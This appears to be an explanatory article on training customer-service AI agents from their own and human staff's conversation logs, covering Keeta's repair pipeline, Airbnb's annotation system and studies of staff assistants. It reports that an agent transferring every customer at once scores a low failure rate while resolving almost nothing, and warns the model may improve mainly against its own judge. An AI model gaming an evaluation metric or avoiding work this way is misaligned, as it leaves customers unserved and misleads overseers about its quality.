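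The balancing rule takes $n_j = \min(c_j, \lambda)$ conversations of kind $j$, where $c_j$ is the number available and $\lambda$ is a common ceiling chosen to fill the training set. Suppose the company wants 9,000 conversations and has 20,000 about late deliveries, 5,000 about wrong items and 1,000 about spilled food. It takes all 1,000 about spills and 4,000 of each other kind. Sampling in proportion to traffic would have included only about 350 about spills. However, balancing leaves the model with fewer training examples of the most common problems.

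Training by imitation took 467 steps of 32 conversations each, or about 15,000 conversations. Jiang and colleagues tested the resulting model, V0, on their 559 simulated cases. A separate program tracks the order and changes it only when a tool call succeeds, so an agent that announces a refund without issuing it fails. The simulated customer can react only to what the agent or the screen has shown. V0 passed 93.0 percent of the cases, compared with 79.0 percent for the untrained Gemma model.

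Language-model reviewers then searched the same simulated conversations for bad decisions along the way. They confirmed failures in 6.42 percent of V0's conversations, 5.59 percent of the untrained model's and 4.60 percent of GPT-5.4's. With real customers, V0's share of four- and five-star ratings was 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's over the same period. Jiang and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the model the company's procedures but not how to avoid the errors that appear once it acts on its own, a problem called compounding error. The screening may have contributed, because removing faulty conversations leaves few examples of recovering from a mistake.

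V0 failed in about 36 of the 559 cases and the untrained model in about 31. Chance could easily produce this difference, so it is weak evidence that training did harm. Reviewers may also have fewer decisions to fault when an agent makes less progress in a conversation.

### Learning from the new model's failures

From 30 July 2026, V0 and GPT-5.4 each served part of Keeta's customers. Each later version learned from failures in the previous version's live conversations, in four stages:

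1. **Find.** A screening model scores each conversation for suspicion. Full review covers the most suspicious ones, some borderline ones and a sample of low-scoring or rare ones, so that new kinds of failure can come to light.
2. **Confirm.** One model writes up the case, and an independent reviewer challenges it. Neither is told which agent held the conversation or how earlier checks had scored it.
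3. **Attribute.** Where possible, the system replays the case while changing the model, the instructions or the tools one at a time. Engineers fix faulty tools and instructions. Only failures caused by the model go into its training.
4. **Repair.** A model writes a replacement for the first wrong decision, and an independent check accepts or rejects it.

An outside commercial model handles inspection, attribution and repair, so Keeta's model never judges its own conversations. The process is slow compared with automatic scoring. Inspecting the refund conversation in which the agent looked up the wrong order took 18.5 minutes.

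A repair may use only what the agent could have known at the time. In one example, a tool reported that a courier had not picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The repair could remove that unsupported claim, but it couldn't insert a status that the tool reported only later.

CARE derives each repair from a single episode. It groups episodes by task to balance the repairs, limiting how many any one kind of problem can contribute. For V5, the limit was typically two repairs for customers who kept asking for a person and five for formulaic words of comfort. These limits left 280 repairs.

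The repairs came from periods with different company policies. Jiang and colleagues checked each one against the policy in force at the time and kept that policy in the model's input. This should teach the model to follow whatever policy it is given instead of memorising one version. They acknowledge that they haven't measured this benefit, because they tested each model only on the latest policy.

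### Why imitation and preference training collapsed

The usual ways to train a model on a repair are to have it imitate the corrected reply or prefer that reply to the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues tried both on V4, using the same 280 repairs. The model trained by imitation began to issue tool calls without stopping and failed a one-case check, so they did not run the full test on it. The model trained on preferences handed customers to a person in its first turn. It passed 15.1 percent of simulated cases, compared with 95.2 percent before this training.

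An agent that transfers every customer immediately had a confirmed-failure rate of 1.88 percent, lower than V5's, because it makes few decisions that a reviewer can fault. A company that selected models by this rate alone would have chosen this agent, even though it resolves almost no customer issues.

The method that worked is called *on-policy self-distillation*. The model in training writes a new reply at the point where it had failed. A frozen copy of the same model, the "teacher", receives the same conversation plus the diagnosis and the repair. At each position in the new reply, both copies assign probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss at one position is

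$$\ell = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{v \in K} q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\Big),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for token $v$, $q$ is the teacher's, and $K$ contains the 32 tokens that the teacher finds most likely.

Suppose the reply so far is "Your food is". Without the diagnosis, the model gives "being" a probability of 0.8 and "not" 0.1. The teacher, a copy of the model that sees the diagnosis, gives "being" 0.1 and "not" 0.8. These tokens add $0.8\log 8 - 0.1\log 8 \approx 1.46$ to the loss. Where the diagnosis makes no difference, the two copies give the same probabilities and the loss is zero, so training leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. With imitation, the model has to fit every word of a text that another model wrote, including the many words unrelated to the mistake.

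Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to this difference and the small number of repairs. Imitation had worked for V0, whose training set was about 50 times as large. But they compared the methods in only one set-up, which trained all of the model's weights on the repairs alone. They didn't test whether mixing in older conversations or adjusting fewer weights would have prevented the collapse.

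### Six versions, offline and live

Jiang and colleagues average the two offline results, the pass rate and the share of conversations without a confirmed failure, into one score. A new version must score at least as high as the deployed one before its live comparison. The last column of the table gives the new version's satisfaction rate minus GPT-5.4's over the same dates.

| Version | Dates in 2026 | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures | Combined score | Live gap in satisfaction |
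|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 30 July–11 August | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 11–18 August | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 points |
| V2 | 18–27 August | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 points |
| V3 | 27 August–4 September | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 points |
| V4 | 10–24 September | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 points |
| V5 | 5–15 October | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 points |
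| GPT-5.4 | – | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |

The second version, V1, was better than V0 on every offline measure, but the live gap widened from 4.6 to 8.0 points. Across all six versions, the correlation between the combined score and the live gap is about 0.7, but with so few versions, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.24 to 0.97. The versions also aren't independent, because each builds on the last.

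Chance may explain V1's result, because few customers left ratings. V0's gap has a reported p-value of 0.03, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If V1's standard error was similar, the difference between the two gaps is only slightly more than one standard error. The simulated test could also have missed a real decline, because it contains a case for each branch of the company policy, so a rare situation can count as much as one that thousands of customers meet every week.

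The later finding that V5 performed about as well as GPT-5.4 is uncertain for the same reason. V5 led by 1.7 points (p = 0.47), which implies a 95 percent interval from about −3 to +6.4, so V5 could be somewhat worse than GPT-5.4 or clearly better. The 6.3-point improvement from V0 to V5 is only about two standard errors. In the last period, V5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on refunds and better on late deliveries and food quality, but the counts for each kind of problem were even smaller.

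The offline fall in failures, from about 36 cases to 11, is too large for chance alone, but it may overstate the improvement. The same inspection procedure found the failures behind the repairs and scored the repaired model, so the model could have improved mainly on the faults this procedure detects. Jiang and colleagues keep the training and test cases apart, but they list optimisation against the same judge as a risk. V5 was also the best of four variants on the 559 cases, which tends to inflate its score, and two of the other three had combined scores below V4's.

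Engineers changed the surrounding software between versions. Each change applied to Keeta's model and GPT-5.4 at the same time, so the live gap within a period is still a fair comparison of the two set-ups. The trend across periods is harder to interpret, since a software fix can help one model more than the other. Jiang and colleagues also have not checked the simulator against real conversations, for example by comparing conversation length, the tools used or the kinds of failure.

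### What replacing the old agent saves

Moving all traffic from GPT-5.4 to Keeta's model would cut the cost per service order by 70.5 percent. The cost of running the model would fall by 92.8 percent, but a fixed cost for machines would remain. These figures imply that model use made up about three quarters of the original cost. The median reply time was 27.7 percent shorter than GPT-5.4's.

Jiang and colleagues count only three costs in calculating these savings. They leave out research, storage, network traffic, extra operations staff and the outside model that inspects conversations around the clock. A service must handle enough orders to cover these costs before replacing its agent saves money. Suppose the old agent costs 10 cents per order, the new one costs 3 cents, and developing and inspecting the new one costs 100,000 euros a month. The company would break even at about 1.4 million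 orders a month. If the new agent also leaves three more customers in 100 dissatisfied, and each costs the company one euro, the net saving falls from 7 to 4 cents per order and the break-even point rises to 2.5 million orders a month.

A company could also switch to a cheaper model without training it. Used this way, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a combined score of 94.37, higher than V0's. Keeta's own model was ahead by 0.02 points after one round of repairs (V1) and by 0.56 after two. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this alternative with real customers, and they don't report its cost.

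### Airbnb's staff judgements

CARE relies on an outside model to find and correct mistakes. The system in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, built at the accommodation-rental company Airbnb, gets this information from the staff who serve the customers. An assistant finds relevant documents and drafts two replies to each message. The staff member then makes four judgements:

1. which draft is better, and by how much
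2. whether to use it, and why
3. which of the documents were relevant
4. what information was missing

A person and a language model check whether each judgement a staff member makes during live work fits what that staff member then writes to the customer. The developers use the judgements to retrain the models that search for documents, rank them and write replies. One update took three months with the earlier method, in which annotators labelled stored conversations in spreadsheets, and weeks with judgements from live work.

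In the pilot, 40 staff members annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per person per day, and handled as many customers as colleagues who didn't annotate. Each judgement took a median of one to two minutes, so a case took roughly six minutes and a day's cases about an hour. Some took far longer. The customers sent messages and expected an answer within hours, so staff had time to annotate that they wouldn't have had in a live chat.

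| Measure (0 to 1) | Before | Retrained on offline labels | Retrained on live judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the first 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the first eight documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Agreement with staff on which sources to cite | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

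The labels from stored conversations alone produced 41 to 70 percent of each gain, so much of the benefit came from retraining on more judgements of any kind. The test also favoured the live method, because the test cases were the most recent tenth of the live judgements and came from the same staff and annotation tool as the training data for the last column. *Agent-in-the-Loop* doesn't report that the two training sets were equal in size.

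Staff preferred the retrained model's drafts in 60 percent of comparisons and the old model's in 33 percent, and the rate at which they used drafts rose by 4.5 percent. The pilot did not randomly assign any customers or staff to the old model. The published results don't include customer satisfaction or the share of problems solved, so it is unclear whether the drafts that staff found more useful also helped customers.

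In a controlled comparison within the study, staff judged about 2,000 cases either during the conversation or afterwards. The timing made little difference to three of the judgements, but reports of missing information agreed with the reviewers' assessment in 76.5 percent of cases when staff made them immediately and 63.9 percent when they waited. Staff apparently forget what they had to look up elsewhere, and service logs lack this information.

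The results also depended on which staff judgements were used for training. Training on the drafts that staff clearly preferred raised the helpfulness score from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered agreement on sources from 0.123 to 0.109. When the developers kept only drafts that staff had both preferred and used, helpfulness was 0.718 and agreement on sources was 0.137. Staff may prefer a pleasant draft but not send it because it is based on the wrong document.

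Preference training on these judgements didn't collapse, unlike the repairs at Keeta. Airbnb had thousands of annotated cases and mixed new and old data equally. In a separate comparison, adding older data to the new raised the share of relevant documents among the first eight by 8 percent on old cases and 4 percent on recent ones. This doesn't prove that mixing would have made the other methods work at Keeta, but it is an obvious thing to try.

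### An assistant trained on past support chats

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of learning from service logs, examined an assistant for human staff. It covered 5,172 support workers at a large American company that sells business software. Most of them worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small firms in the United States. The assistant suggested replies and links to documentation, which staff could use, edit or ignore.

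The assistant's developers built it on GPT-3, an early large language model, and trained it on past chats labelled with results such as whether the problem was solved and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. This is offline learning from pooled records, although the assistant's suggestions reached customers only if a person chose to send them.

The company introduced the assistant in stages, mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Only two people could give the required training, so members of the same team received access at different times. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each person's results after access with the change over the same months among colleagues without it. They also adjusted for time in the job, because new staff improve anyway.

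Staff with the assistant resolved 0.30 more chats per hour, a rise of 15 percent. The average chat was 3.7 minutes shorter than the baseline of 43 minutes. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed on average. The effects differed greatly between workers.

| Staff, before they received the assistant | Change in chats resolved per hour | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
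| Less than one month in the job | +0.7 | Better |
| More than one year in the job | None | Slightly worse |
| Least skilled fifth | +0.5 (36 percent) | Better |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change | Slightly worse |

According to the published version, the assistant made the most experienced and most skilled workers slightly faster but slightly lowered the quality of their work. It also helped newcomers become competent sooner. Staff who had used it for two months performed as well as colleagues with more than six months in the job and no assistant.

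This evidence is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but managers decided who received the assistant and when. If they gave it first to people who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also used the date on which the assistant first reached a person's team, which depends less on that person, and found gains at least as large. An earlier randomised pilot gave similar results, but it had only about 50 participants, and the records of its control group were unavailable.

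### How the habits of the best staff spread

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed on what the best workers do. These workers, for example, ask more questions before they propose a solution. Newcomers benefit from such suggestions, while the best workers mostly get their own practices back. Three findings fit this explanation:

- The wording of the least and most skilled workers became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity of their chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61.
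- Staff stayed faster when the assistant was out of order, especially if they had used it for several months and had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned something.
- Time savings were largest for moderately rare problems, at 14 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the most common and 11 percent for the rarest. Staff already knew how to solve the common ones, and the assistant had few examples of the rarest.

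The study compares having an assistant with having none, so it can't show whether an assistant trained on average workers' chats would have done as well as one trained on the best workers' chats. Similar wording could also come from everyone using the same suggestions, or from changes in what customers asked.

An experiment at Alibaba confirms some of these results and qualifies others. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company gave a randomly chosen group of staff an assistant trained partly on service chats from its shopping platform Taobao. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Staff who had it worked faster and received better ratings, but their customers were no less likely to return with the same problem within three days.

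A company that measured only ratings would have concluded that the assistant solved more problems. For the best fifth of staff, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these employees worked. They handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they took longer to return to each customer. Random assignment to the assistant makes the average effects more convincing than those from a staged introduction, but the explanation for the decline among the best staff remains an interpretation.

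### Who is rewarded for the data

The workers whose chats train the assistant don't necessarily gain from it. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, managers estimated that 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay came from bonuses, which depended on targets such as chats per hour. The best workers hardly became faster, so they were unlikely to earn a higher bonus. Managers also warned that the company might raise the targets if too many people met them.

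Such bonuses don't reward workers for the value of a new solution as training data. Suppose a worker spends 20 extra minutes finding the cause of an unfamiliar fault, and the assistant later uses that finding to save five minutes in each of 200 chats. The company saves 1,000 minutes, but the worker finishes fewer chats that day. If an adequate suggestion is already on the screen, the worker is better off accepting it.

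In a 2024 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether and how companies should pay workers for the data they provide. In the later manuscript, they write that pay that encourages people to contribute to training could become important. They have no data on individual pay and don't test any such scheme. One manager reported that some contact centres already have skilled staff review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. At Airbnb, staff also produce judgements for training as part of their ordinary work. In both cases, producing training data becomes a task that a company could measure and pay for, rather than a by-product of service.

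### When the old records stop

A company that replaces its staff or its old agent loses the source of its records. Those records can become less useful even while the staff are still there. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even the most skilled workers followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. The logs then contain fewer of the workers' own solutions for the next model to learn from. This had not yet weakened the assistant during the study, since workers who received a later version gained about as much in their first month as those who had received an earlier one.

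Some systems depend directly on human answers. Liu, He and Zhang (2026), in *Help Without Being Asked*, describe a support agent on ByteDance's cloud platform that stays in the conversation after a human analyst takes over. When it can't answer a customer's question, it waits for the analyst's reply and stores the question and answer to use later. This works well while analysts keep solving new problems, but if the company employs fewer analysts because the agent now handles familiar questions, fewer people will be left to solve those problems.

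At Keeta, GPT-5.4's conversations supplied only the first training set. Jiang and colleagues planned for a time when those records would stop, so each later version learns from its own failures. But as the agent improves, it produces fewer failures to learn from. At the first model's offline failure rate, 1,000 conversations would yield about 64 failures, and at V5's rate about 20. Corrections come from the outside model and the written company policy, so unwritten staff practices enter this process only if someone adds them to the policy.

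The new records also show less variety, because a single AI agent handles the same request mostly in one way. A team of 300 people handles it in many ways, so a company can compare the results, allowing for reasons behind people's choices that the records don't show. The AI agent's log contains few examples of the alternatives, and training a new agent to imitate it preserves the old agent's habits, including faulty ones.

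One remedy is to keep sending a small random share of requests to experienced staff, who handle them without the assistant's suggestions. If the share weren't random, the staff's log could be limited to hard cases the agent passed on. A service with 10,000 conversations a day that reserves 2 percent for staff collects about 6,000 human conversations a month. A task that accounts for 1 percent of requests would appear in about 60 of them, so collecting 50 examples of each of two possible actions would take nearly two months, even if staff used both equally often. If a human conversation costs 3 euros and an automated one costs 10 cents, reserving this share for staff adds 580 euros a day.

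A company can also leave some traffic with the old agent. Keeta's savings grow almost in proportion to the traffic moved to the new agent, from 21.7 percent with 30 percent of traffic to 35.8 percent with half and 70.5 percent with all of it. Leaving 5 percent with GPT-5.4 would reduce the saving by only about 3.5 percentage points. The company would keep a fallback and a comparison group that goes through the same seasons, software changes and policies as the new agent. Because Keeta's customers leave few ratings, a group that small could reveal only large differences within a week or two, and the company would need to pool results over months to detect smaller ones.
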